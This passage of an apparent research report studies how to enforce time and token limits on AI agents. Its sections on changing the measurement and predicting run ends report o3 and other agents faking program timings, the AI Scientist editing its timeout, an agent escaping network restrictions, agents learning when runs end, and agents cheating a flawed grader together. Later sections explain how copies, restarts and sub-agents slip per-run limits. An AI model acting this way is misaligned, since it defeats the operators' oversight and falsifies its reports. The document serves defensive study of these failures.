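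The token cap apparently never stopped a run, so the 90% saving came from the limit on rounds, the information about the budget, or both. Ye and Tan report a variance in token use of 10.1 million for the 70 runs with a contract. A single run reaching 50,000 tokens would have brought that variance to about 31 million by itself.

The hard layer did act in another experiment, in which three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. The monitor halted one agent after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40% over its budget of 40,000. Ye and Tan count this as evidence that enforcement works, but a check between calls cannot prevent such an overrun when the last call is large.

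A smaller test used 24 scenarios that required urgent crisis messages. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract finished the same task. This single case suggests that a limit on rounds can help an agent finish a task as well as save money.

### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reserves tokens before every call. The paper assumes an attacker who can control what the agent reads, such as documents and error messages, and who uses this to make the agent waste tokens. All model requests and tool calls pass through a gateway that the operator controls. The agent has no keys to the model or the tools, so it cannot bypass the gateway.

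For each call, the gateway goes through four stages:

- It reserves the maximum number of tokens the call could use.
- It records the call and sends it.
- It replaces the reservation with the actual cost from the provider's record, whether or not the call succeeded.
- It checks the result and any side effects before passing the result to the agent.

If the connection fails and the gateway cannot tell whether a call went through, it keeps the full reservation until it finds out. At every moment the accounts satisfy

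H = S + P + A

where H is the cap for the whole run, S is what the agent has used, P is what the gateway has reserved, and A is what remains. Since P and A cannot be negative, S never exceeds H.

Tool calls use no tokens directly, so a token cap alone would let an agent run commands indefinitely. The gateway separately limits the number of calls and the duration and result size of each call, and a deadline applies to the whole run.

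The operator's software also divides the task into subtasks before the run and gives each a one-time token budget based on what similar tasks used in ordinary runs. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't give it more tokens. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the system can try again using a recovery reserve, which is a fixed share of H. All subtasks share this reserve and a maximum number of attempts, and neither is refilled.

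Chen and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench, a set of tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and telecoms. The comparison agent had the same subtasks, maximum number of steps and outer deadline, but none of the gateway's budgets. When nobody interfered, the system made little difference overall. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate was 86% with the system and 83% without it.

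The results under attack, which Chen and colleagues report in detail for Qwen, varied with the kind of attack. At the highest intensity of each:

- Oversized tool results drove the comparison agent to 912,800 tokens per task. The gateway held the figure to about 211,000, at a cost of three percentage points in success.
- Misleading text that stayed in the conversation raised use to 274,700 tokens without the gateway and 212,800 with it. But the success rate was 43% with the gateway and 57% without.
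- Repeated errors made little difference to use, at 218,300 tokens without the gateway and 207,200 with it. Success was slightly higher with it, at 48% against 43%.

Chen and colleagues switched on every part of the design at once in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed. The large saving on oversized results, for instance, may come more from the limit on their size than from the token accounts. The recovery reserve is an exception because they also ran the system without it. Across all intensities, the reserve raised success from 21% to 58% for misleading text, from 23% to 64% for oversized results and from 31% to 55% for repeated errors. In each case, the recoveries used less than 40% of the reserve on average.

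S is guaranteed to stay below H only if the operator's software, the gateway and the provider's counts are all sound. If a provider's record shows a higher cost than the gateway reserved, the gateway ends the run and the guarantee no longer covers that run. The design protects an operator from a manipulated agent, but it doesn't protect a verifier who doesn't trust the operator, because the operator runs the gateway.

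### When several limits apply

A run usually has several limits at once, and the one that ends it may not be the one the operator had in mind. AOS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests how agents handle tasks that keep arriving while they work. On its heavy workloads, the configuration limited the agent's working phase to 43,200 seconds, or twelve hours, and the container's lifetime to 24 hours. It also limited each request to the sandbox to 14,400 seconds. In effect the whole working phase came under that last setting, so the run had a limit of

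min(14,400, 43,200, 86,400) = 14,400 seconds

In one set of 15 runs, every run ended between 14,400 and 14,405 seconds because the request limit stopped it long before the twelve-hour agent limit. Cutting the agent limit to six hours would have changed nothing. When Zhu and colleagues wanted ten-hour runs, they had to raise the request limit to 36,000 seconds. In their tests of single tasks, the agent limit did apply because it was 5,400 seconds and the request limit was 7,200.

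In the same experiments, the limits in force did not match those in the configuration files. The files set no limit on grading, yet in 54 runs the grading stopped at exactly 10,801 seconds, so a default limit of three hours was presumably in force. The files did set a memory limit of 8 GiB, but the containers did not enforce it, and 12 of the 75 scored runs on heavy workloads exceeded it. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this afterwards by giving no credit for tasks that an agent finished after exceeding the memory limit.

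A configuration file is therefore weak evidence of the limit on a run. A better test is to start a harmless program that would run forever and see when it is stopped. In AOS-Bench, all 15 runs stopped within five seconds of four hours, so an external clock can be accurate once a limit applies.

### Expiry and stopping on command

All these limits end a run unless somebody with the power to change them does so. Under most recent political and corporate proposals, the AI instead keeps running until somebody orders it to stop.

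Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after an incident, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct by an AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order would have to be proportionate, so the department might first require a company to restrict access or reduce computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no switch of its own.

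According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

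The bill might not have covered the incident that preceded it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That incident began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill applies to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, so the government's power is poorly suited to stopping an individual run. Senator John Kennedy proposed a separate bill that would let companies decide whether to use the switch. Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track Kennedy's bill on 16 September (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

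After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its procedures for training runs and evaluations (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). Automated monitors are now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default after an alert, but people still have to carry it out. OpenAI told members of Congress that it was building "automated shutdown" capabilities (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*). In September, Axios reported "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as a goal, not a working system.

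Stopping a run can be slow when it depends on a person. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours (Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*). OpenAI revised its procedures as a result. A one-hour limit on the run would have ended it sooner, even if nobody had noticed the breach.

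Stopping on command also fails if the monitor misses the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. A clock doesn't need to detect anything, but it does nothing before the deadline, while a good monitor could stop a dangerous run within minutes. The two work best together because, as in the earlier formula, the loss then depends on whichever stops the agent first.

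### The case for discretion

A fixed deadline stops a run even if it is going well. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, agents solved 50 logic puzzles under different time limits. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, 26% of the attempts timed out and 70% succeeded. With 90 seconds and more reasoning, 10% timed out and 86% succeeded. If a timeout counts as a failure, most of the failures at the shorter limit were timeouts. Some of those agents might have needed only a few more seconds, which a person watching would probably have given them.

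A shutdown does more harm when other people depend on the work. Paul objected that a broad requirement in the Senate bill could reach search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions. Automatic shutdown can also be set off by false alarms. If a company does 10,000 runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, ten good runs will be interrupted every day. OpenAI's half-hour for human review is meant for such cases.

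Enforcing a limit includes making it safe to stop the agent. AWS tells operators to prepare a way to end a run gracefully and routines to clean up after a run that times out. The House bill could require developers to move services that depend on a stopped AI to a backup. The supervisor can also warn the agent when it has used, say, 80% of its time, and then allow only actions that save or undo work.

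The reservation rule applies to time as well as tokens when a step can't be safely interrupted. If moving a set of records can take up to ten minutes, the gateway refuses to start the move once less than ten minutes remain. This wastes some time at the end of a run but avoids a half-finished move. The rule doesn't help with work that has to continue without a break, such as controlling a machine that would be dangerous if left alone. A short fixed limit is a poor choice for such work unless another system can take over.

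The operator can also set some time aside before the run, as Chen and colleagues do with tokens. For example, a two-hour limit could consist of 105 minutes for ordinary work and 15 that the agent can use only to recover from an interruption. This gives some flexibility without changing the total.

If that is not enough, somebody other than the operator could decide on extensions. A limit that an outside party can extend still meets the definition of non-discretionary, since nobody taking part in the run can change it. The rules would have to fix the size and number of extensions, because otherwise an approver who always says yes would leave the run with no limit. If the limit is two hours and the rules allow at most two 30-minute extensions, a verifier should assume the run will last three hours when judging what it could do.

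The approver also has to be independent of the operator in practice. A colleague at the same company with the same launch date would have much the same reasons to let the run continue.

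## How do agents behave under a limit?

A time allowance or extension is useful only if the agent works during it. Four kinds of behaviour can interfere with this, and they are easy to confuse. An agent may misjudge time and stop too early or too late. It may finish early and idle for the rest of the time. It may change the measurement, for example by altering a timer. It may try to learn when its run will end. An agent that sleeps for an hour hasn't tampered with anything, and one that runs ten minutes over may simply have lost track of time, so evidence of one behaviour is weak evidence of the others.

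### Working for a requested time

AgentTime, by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, web research and office work, without the benchmarks' own time limits. They tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent did each task from scratch in three separate runs, with instructions to work for a different length of time in each. Each length was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so that the shortest might be too little for the task and the longest more than it needed. Across all tasks, the requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The timer outside the container recorded how long each run lasted.

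A run was on time if it ended within 5% of the request, which for one hour means between 57 and 63 minutes.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error (factor) | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

The typical error is a geometric mean that treats runs ending early and runs ending late the same way. For a one-hour request, runs of 30 minutes and two hours are both off by a factor of two.

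Fable's running time depended much more on the task than on the time requested. It ran late on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The exception was open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, where there is always something left to improve and a request 16 times longer made Fable work about eight times longer. Fable may stop when it considers the task finished, which is often what a user wants, so the 4% figure doesn't show that it can't keep track of time.

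Other misses look like poor timekeeping. When the researchers asked Fable, running in Codex, to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then noted that it should pace itself against the requested time, and answered after 15 minutes. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests, where one slow step can make a run late. In one set of runs through an outside service, Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds, and a run with a 75-second request counted as late after 78.75 seconds.

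The harness had much less effect than the model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable was on time in 1 of 98 runs in Codex and 5 of 98 in its usual harness. Astra was on time in 27% of runs in Claude Code, compared with 61% in Codex. Even in Claude Code, Astra adjusted its running time to the request far more than Fable did in either harness.

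### Estimating time before and after a run

An agent can keep to a requested time and still be poor at predicting how long a task will take. The researchers asked each agent for a forecast, then had it do the task in a separate run with no requested time. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it missed requested times by a factor of only 1.18.

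Agents' estimates of how long a finished run took depend heavily on the evidence they have. The researchers asked agents for these estimates on 23 tasks. With the usual session record, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, its error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's errors rose to about 2.6. Astra initially gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers without cues, and the researchers had to ask again for a best guess.

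Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those, the typical errors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. The agents seem to work out the time from their records rather than sense it. Every transcript the researchers examined contained time cues, such as how long each tool call took, so an agent can often estimate its running time without a clock.

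### Judging how much budget is left

Agents also misjudge their token use, but in the opposite direction. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, web search, software repair, and a simulated warehouse with budgets for money, time and space. They recorded each agent doing the task without a budget. Then they replayed the record up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

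For runs that succeeded, a range scored

score = 1 − (width of the range / amount really needed)

if it contained the right amount, and zero otherwise. If the agent really needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scored 0.6, while a range of 1,100 to 1,300 scored nothing. This rewards a model for being precise but penalizes it for being precisely wrong.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually warned of failure only in the last fifth. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with skill at estimating (about 0.35). In web search, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimated ranges contained the right amount more often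 (36.5% against 23.1%).

The warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 40 of 100 runs would fail and every run would otherwise use the same number of tokens, early stopping would save 11% to 26% of all tokens and lose about two to four successful runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the operator values a successful run.

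AgentTime's agents mostly overestimated how long they would take, while BAGEN's models underestimated how much they would need. The experiments used different models, tasks and units, so these results don't conflict. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that models learn from text that describes how long tasks take people, and have seen much less about how many tokens an agent needs.

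An agent may also leave most of a budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents separate limits on web searches and on opening pages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising each limit from 30 to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent usually stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

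Agents did better when shown their remaining budget after every tool call. With this display and a limit of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of a set of hard search questions correctly, about the same as the 12.6% it achieved with a limit of 100 and no display. It made 40% fewer searches, and each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9. With a limit of 100, the display improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but it is unlikely that all nine are.

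The display came with brief advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the advice may account for part of the gain. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may use a large budget without prompting. The result is useful for limits counted outside the agent because it shows that an agent can benefit from reading a meter it cannot change.

### Filling the time

A run can end on time without the agent having worked throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of runs that ended on time and counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was still running. Among 49 of Astra's runs on tasks other than exam questions, 11 met this standard. In 24 others the agent re-checked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. Fable had only four on-time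 runs and worked to the end in all of them.

The 14 sleeping runs are 29% of those 49 but only 9% of the 158 Astra runs the researchers could classify, which also include exam questions and runs that missed the requested time. Re-checking was more common, at 47% of the 158, and is harder to judge because it may catch a mistake or just use up time. Padding can also take little work and be easy to spot. Fable had the answer to one exam question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

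The wording of the request probably encouraged this, since it told the agent to work for the "full" period. An agent that had finished could disobey by stopping early, look for more to do, or wait. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest, but scores were the same at both for nearly two thirds of tasks and higher at the longest for only about a quarter. Some gains were large, though. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

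Ofengenden and Andriushchenko state that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent is evading a monitor. They did not test whether agents tell their users that they waited. Their results come from one run per task and requested time, one wording of the request, and three agents from two companies at the highest reasoning setting. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, and serving speed affected the running times.

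The durations were requests rather than forced stops, and only 41 runs reached the hidden cutoff. AgentTime therefore measures how well agents follow an instruction about time, not how they behave when they know they are about to be cut off.

### Changing the measurement

The best-known case of an agent changing its own time limit is from August 2024, and it is disputed. The company Sakana AI had built the AI Scientist, a system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Sakana's paper reported that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In other runs, its code either kept launching new copies of itself until somebody intervened or saved nearly a terabyte of files.

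*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a commentary from the same month, took these episodes as early, harmless examples of an AI seeking more resources to achieve its goal. A reader who had studied the code Sakana released replied with a more innocent explanation, that the system had changed something it had permission to change. The system repeatedly edited an experiment file, which a separate program then ran, and the timer it edited seemed to be inside that file. The released instructions neither prohibited changing the time limit nor suggested that it differed from the rest of the file.

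The reader could not settle the question because the published screenshot matched none of the released logs and seemed to come from an earlier version. Another reader compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to make a failing test pass without understanding what the test is for. The innocent explanation seems more likely for the time limit, given where the timer apparently was, but under either explanation the operator would no longer have had a working limit. The released version puts the timeout in the program that runs the experiments, which the system apparently cannot edit. When Sakana AI later announced that the work had been published in *Nature*, its list of limitations included naive ideas and invented citations but not this episode.

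There is clearer evidence that agents falsify the speed of programs they write. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for an AI chip. The model returned an answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and it interfered with the timing, so its program appeared to take almost no time. METR found cheating of some kind in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks and in about 30% on another. In the second collection, the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier or suggested the idea.

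Several groups have since reported false speeds:

- *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model to write faster chip programs. In the first attempt, 82 of 250 programs exploited a timer that covered only part of the chip's work, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times.
- In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the checks rejected 14.5% of the submitted programs for cheating. Programs that replaced the timing functions made up 3.3% of all submissions, and another 2.5% hid work from the timer. The most common trick was to calculate with less precision than the task required.
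- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes an agent that had to make a program four times as fast. It edited the script that measured the speed and reported a speedup of 5.1 times, of which 4.7 came from the edits.
- *InferenceBench* (2026) reports a run by GPT-5.3 Codex in which a language model appeared to generate 118 million tokens per second, about two million times the 60 tokens per second in the earlier examples. The agent had subverted the measurement. The run still passed a separate quality check, with 122 correct answers where 121.6 were needed.

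These percentages measure different things. The 82 programs came from a training process that rewarded the model for measured speed, so once it found the loophole, training reinforced its use. SOL-ExecBench counts finished submissions, and METR's figures include cheating that had nothing to do with time. In all these cases, the agents falsified the speed of a program they had written or set up, and none of them extended its own run. The cases show that agents will alter a timer they can reach when it determines their score, which is a good reason to keep the clock that times their run out of reach.

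Telling an agent not to cheat does not reliably stop it. METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research. When METR asked o3 about one such plan, it answered ten times out of ten that the plan went against the user's intention. Misunderstanding is therefore a much weaker explanation here than in the AI Scientist case.

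Agents may also stop heeding a warning when they see others ignore it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematics problems and warned them that it would detect any attempt to bypass verification. After one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. Some agents saw false proofs pass and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Only 14% of the agents cheated, though, and 24% refused and objected, for example by reporting the flaw.

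People can cheat on time too. METR paid human testers for good scores. It knew of only one who cheated the way the models did, but some occasionally started their clocks late. METR acknowledges that this gave the testers an easier way to cheat than the models had.

### Predicting the end of a run

Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports that, during a timed web-research task, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's tried to find out when their runs would end. According to Clark, OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

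The investigators could read what the agents posted but not their private reasoning, so the agents' motives are uncertain. An agent may have ordinary reasons to learn its deadline, such as saving its work or choosing a method that fits the time left. The same knowledge could also help an agent act just before shutdown, when nobody would have time to respond. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore describe control over running time as useful but open to misuse.

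### What an outside timer can prevent

An outside timer works best against tampering. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a test of agents that write chip programs, runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the agent's program can't modify. *CANN Bench* (2026) requires the evaluator to control every step of the measurement. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) also uses instructions to discourage cheating, but does not rely on them to prevent it. METR's experience with o3 supports that choice.

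A timer outside the agent can still miss some of the work it is meant to measure. The programs in CUDA-L1 didn't have to alter the clock, because it didn't cover some of their work. RealisticTritonBench avoids this by testing each program in conditions close to real use, so that hidden work either adds to the measured time or makes the result wrong. The clock for a whole run likewise needs to start early enough and stop late enough to cover all the work the agent launches.

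When an agent misjudges time, an outside timer can keep it from running late but not from stopping early. If Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had stopped every run at the requested time, none of the three agents could have run late, but 55% of Fable's runs would still have ended early. The search experiments suggest that showing the agent a countdown may help it finish in time, and this does not weaken the limit as long as the outside timer enforces it.

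A timer neither prevents nor reveals padding, but a token count reveals some of it. If an agent generates 60 tokens a second for 20 minutes and then sleeps, it produces 72,000 tokens, not the 288,000 in the earlier two-hour example. But an agent that needlessly re-checks its work could use all 288,000, and somebody would have to examine the work to detect the padding. A sleeping agent doesn't break a limit meant to contain harm, although its access keys stay valid longer than the task needs. Operators can discourage padding by calling the two hours a maximum and letting the agent stop when it is done.

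An outside timer also can't keep an agent from predicting its deadline. If every run lasts exactly two hours, an agent that learns this once can work out when later runs will end from the time cues in its record. An operator could instead choose a secret stopping time between 100 and 120 minutes for each run and tell the agent to save its work by minute 100. The two-hour maximum would still hold, but the agent couldn't know exactly when the run would end, and the operator would lose up to 20 minutes of work on each run.

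## Does the limit hold when work is split, restarted or left running?

A perfect clock on one run does not limit how many runs there are. If a one-hour limit applies to each of 1,200 agents, they can work for 1,200 agent-hours between them, as much as one agent working for 50 days without a break, and none of them exceeds its limit. If N agents run side by side, each run lasts at most T, and each agent can restart R times, then

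total agent-time ≤ N × T × (R + 1)

A per-run limit fixes only T. This protects an operator from one agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't bound what the work as a whole can achieve.

### Copies and helpers

Hosting platforms make it easy to run many agents at once. Cloudflare, which runs other companies' programs on its network, allows tens of millions of agents to run concurrently on one account, according to Cloudflare's *Limits*. On AWS's agent service, each session gets its own small virtual machine, and AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* explains that each machine has independent timers. The customer's program chooses the session identifiers, so it can start 1,200 sessions by creating 1,200 identifiers. AWS leaves any limit on sessions per user to the customer (AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*).

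Sub-agents can multiply an allowance even faster. Suppose an agent can start three sub-agents, each with the same allowance as its own, and each of those can do the same. After four generations, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 times the original allowance.

A meter may also miss work done by sub-agents. UK AISI warns in its reference documentation for Inspect that the working limit doesn't count anything a sub-agent does while another part of the agent is waiting. This is looser than the rule in *Setting Limits*, so an operator should test which rule the installed version follows.

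Running more copies of an agent can replace a longer run only for some tasks. A thousand agents can search a thousand files in an hour, but they can't speed up an experiment in which each step depends on the result of the one before. If such an experiment takes longer than the limit on a single run, somebody has to carry the results from one run to the next.

### Restarts and saved state

On AWS's platform, a virtual machine can run for at most eight hours, and nothing can reset that timer. But when the machine stops, the session remains valid, and the next request routinely starts it on a new machine with up to another eight hours, so the timer doesn't limit how long the session can run in total.

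E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, has a similar rule. A sandbox on its Pro plan can run continuously for up to 24 hours, but E2B states that pausing and resuming it resets this limit, so a customer can keep using the same sandbox indefinitely. Pausing saves the sandbox's files and memory, including any running programs.

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* goes further and describes intermittent running as normal for agents, which it calls "durable identities, not always-on processes". An agent sleeps until a message, an email or a scheduled task wakes it, then loads its saved state, does some work and goes back to sleep. This reduces cost, because if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need computing at any moment.

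Each Cloudflare agent has 30 seconds of processor time by default, and the allowance renews with every request, message or scheduled task. A separate *Limits* page for the underlying service gives the same rule for requests and messages, and adds that customers can raise the allowance to five minutes. An agent that uses more than 30 seconds between requests faces only "a heightened chance" of eviction. Cloudflare's example of a project-management agent wakes every 30 minutes to check progress, or 48 times a day, which allows it 24 minutes of processor time daily. Each scheduled task can run for up to 15 minutes of elapsed time, for a total of 12 hours a day. The processor-time count, like any local one, excludes the model's own computing.

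Platforms set these limits to keep one program from occupying a machine forever, and renewing the limit for each request serves that purpose well. But because the limit renews, a verifier who reads "30 seconds" or "eight hours" in a platform's documentation learns almost nothing about how long the agent's work can go on.

Restarting an agent with its saved state is nearly as good as letting it run longer. Suppose a task needs five hours of progress and each run may last one hour. An agent that starts from nothing each time never finishes. If it can read the previous run's notes and needs ten minutes to catch up, the first run contributes 60 minutes of progress and each later run contributes 50, so the sixth run finishes the task.

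Until recently, many platforms threw this state away. In March 2026, AWS announced that customers can set up a directory whose files remain available to the next machine after the current one shuts down (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage*, 2026). Previously, the agent lost those files when its session stopped. Vercel, another hosting company, now makes sandboxes persistent by default and starts each resumed session from a snapshot of the last one.

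An agent can also stop while a job it started keeps running. For work that takes hours or days, Cloudflare recommends that the agent start the job, hibernate, and wake when the job finishes. An agent that spends five minutes starting a 20-hour simulation and five minutes reading the result has been active for ten minutes. Ending the agent's container and cancelling its keys, as described earlier, stops such a job only if the job runs in that container or needs those keys.

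### A limit that follows the work

A limit can cover work that is split, restarted or left running only if the meter can identify which runs belong together. Temporal, which makes software for running long, multi-step programs, has one timeout for a single run and another for the whole execution. The execution timeout, which is infinite by default, covers retries and any new runs that a program starts to continue its own work. If it were set to two hours, the execution would end after two hours even if the program restarted ten times.

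Someone other than the agent should assign the identity that links the runs, and if a verifier relies on that identity, the operator should not assign it either. Otherwise they could get a new allowance by creating a new identity. Tying the limit to a customer's account is simple, but it counts unrelated work together and misses work done under a second account. Tying it to a task is more precise, but someone has to decide whether "improve the search program" and "make the search program faster" are the same task.

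An operator can apply limits at several levels at once. Lens' *Spending limits* describes caps for an organisation, a user, an agent and a single sandbox, with the tightest one taking effect. The agent's cap covers one agent identity across all its sandboxes, so the agent can't exceed it by opening another sandbox.

The runs also need a single shared account that every agent draws on. Docker's *Budget* describes a ceiling on money, tokens or working time for a whole run, and the usage of every participating agent counts toward it. A run has no budget unless the operator declares one. Guild, a platform for agents, counts the tokens and model calls of the entire tree of agents together when an event triggers the run. In a chat, however, the count restarts with each message from the user, so a chat with 40 messages has 40 successive allowances. That is reasonable if a person writes each message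 and reads the reply, because the person can stop the work at any point, but it offers little protection if another program writes the messages.

With a shared ledger, a parent agent can give its helpers budgets only by subtracting them from its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

where B is the parent's budget and b₁ to bₙ are the budgets of its n helpers. They suggest keeping 10% to 15% of B in reserve and returning whatever a helper does not use to a common pool. Suppose a parent has 1,000,000 tokens, keeps 100,000 and gives 300,000 to each of three helpers. If one helper finishes after using 180,000, its remaining 120,000 go back, and the pool now holds 220,000. If another helper starts helpers of its own, their budgets come out of its 300,000. The whole tree has a million tokens whether it contains three agents or 300.

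The law limits what the parent hands out, but helpers can still spend more than they receive. In Ye and Tan's test with three agents and a total budget of 100,000 tokens, the allocations respected the law in all 50 trials. But in one of those trials, the agent mentioned earlier overspent its budget by 16,000 tokens, slightly more than a reserve of 10% to 15% would have covered. Giving each helper a budget guarantees the total limit only if something also enforces each helper's budget exactly.

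Wall-clock time needs a different rule, because two helpers running in parallel don't use it up twice as fast. The parent agent should pass on its deadline, not the length of its allowance. Suppose an agent with a two-hour limit starts a helper after 1 hour and 50 minutes. If the helper gets a fresh two hours, it could run until 3 hours and 50 minutes after the parent started, but if it inherits the deadline, it has ten minutes. An inherited deadline doesn't limit the number of helpers, so the ledger also has to count agent-hours, tokens or money.

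### When the meter reports late

A shared ledger can also be out of date, because each of many workers can have a call in progress that it doesn't yet include. Even with one worker and a check between calls, the total can exceed the limit by almost one call, as an earlier section showed.

Suppose w workers share a limit of L tokens, no call uses more than c, and the ledger records a call only when it ends. A worker may start a call whenever the recorded total is below L. At the moment the last permitted call starts, the recorded total is at most L − 1. Anything missing from the record belongs to calls in progress, and there are at most w of those, including the new one. So

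final total ≤ (L − 1) + w × c

With a limit of 1,000,000 tokens and 20 workers making calls of up to 32,000 tokens each, the total can reach 999,999 + 640,000 = 1,639,999 tokens, or 64% over the limit. With 1,200 workers, it can reach about 39.4 million.

The excess grows if finished calls also take time to reach the ledger. If the ledger updates every δ seconds, w workers that each generate v tokens a second can add roughly another w × v × δ tokens. Twenty workers generating 60 tokens a second each would add about 720,000 tokens if the ledger updated every ten minutes.

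In April 2026 GitLab, whose software helps companies develop code, introduced a monthly cap on the credits that a company's agents and other AI features can use. GitLab (2026) acknowledges that a small amount of usage may continue after a company reaches the cap, because its system synchronises usage data periodically and not in real time. The same announcement calls the cap a hard ceiling and suggests that an engineering manager could tell the finance department that spending will never exceed the approved amount. A slight excess is tolerable on a monthly bill, especially as managers can raise or switch off the cap mid-month, but would be a more serious problem for a limit meant to contain an agent.

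Reserving tokens before each call removes the excess here too, provided that the ledger checks the balance and makes the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise two workers could both find the same 32,000 tokens available and reserve them. However, reservations tie up a large share of the budget. Twenty workers that each reserve 32,000 tokens hold 640,000 in total, so the ledger may have to refuse a worker's reservation when the group has used only a little over 360,000. The worker can try again once other calls finish and release their unused tokens.

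### Leases and their clocks

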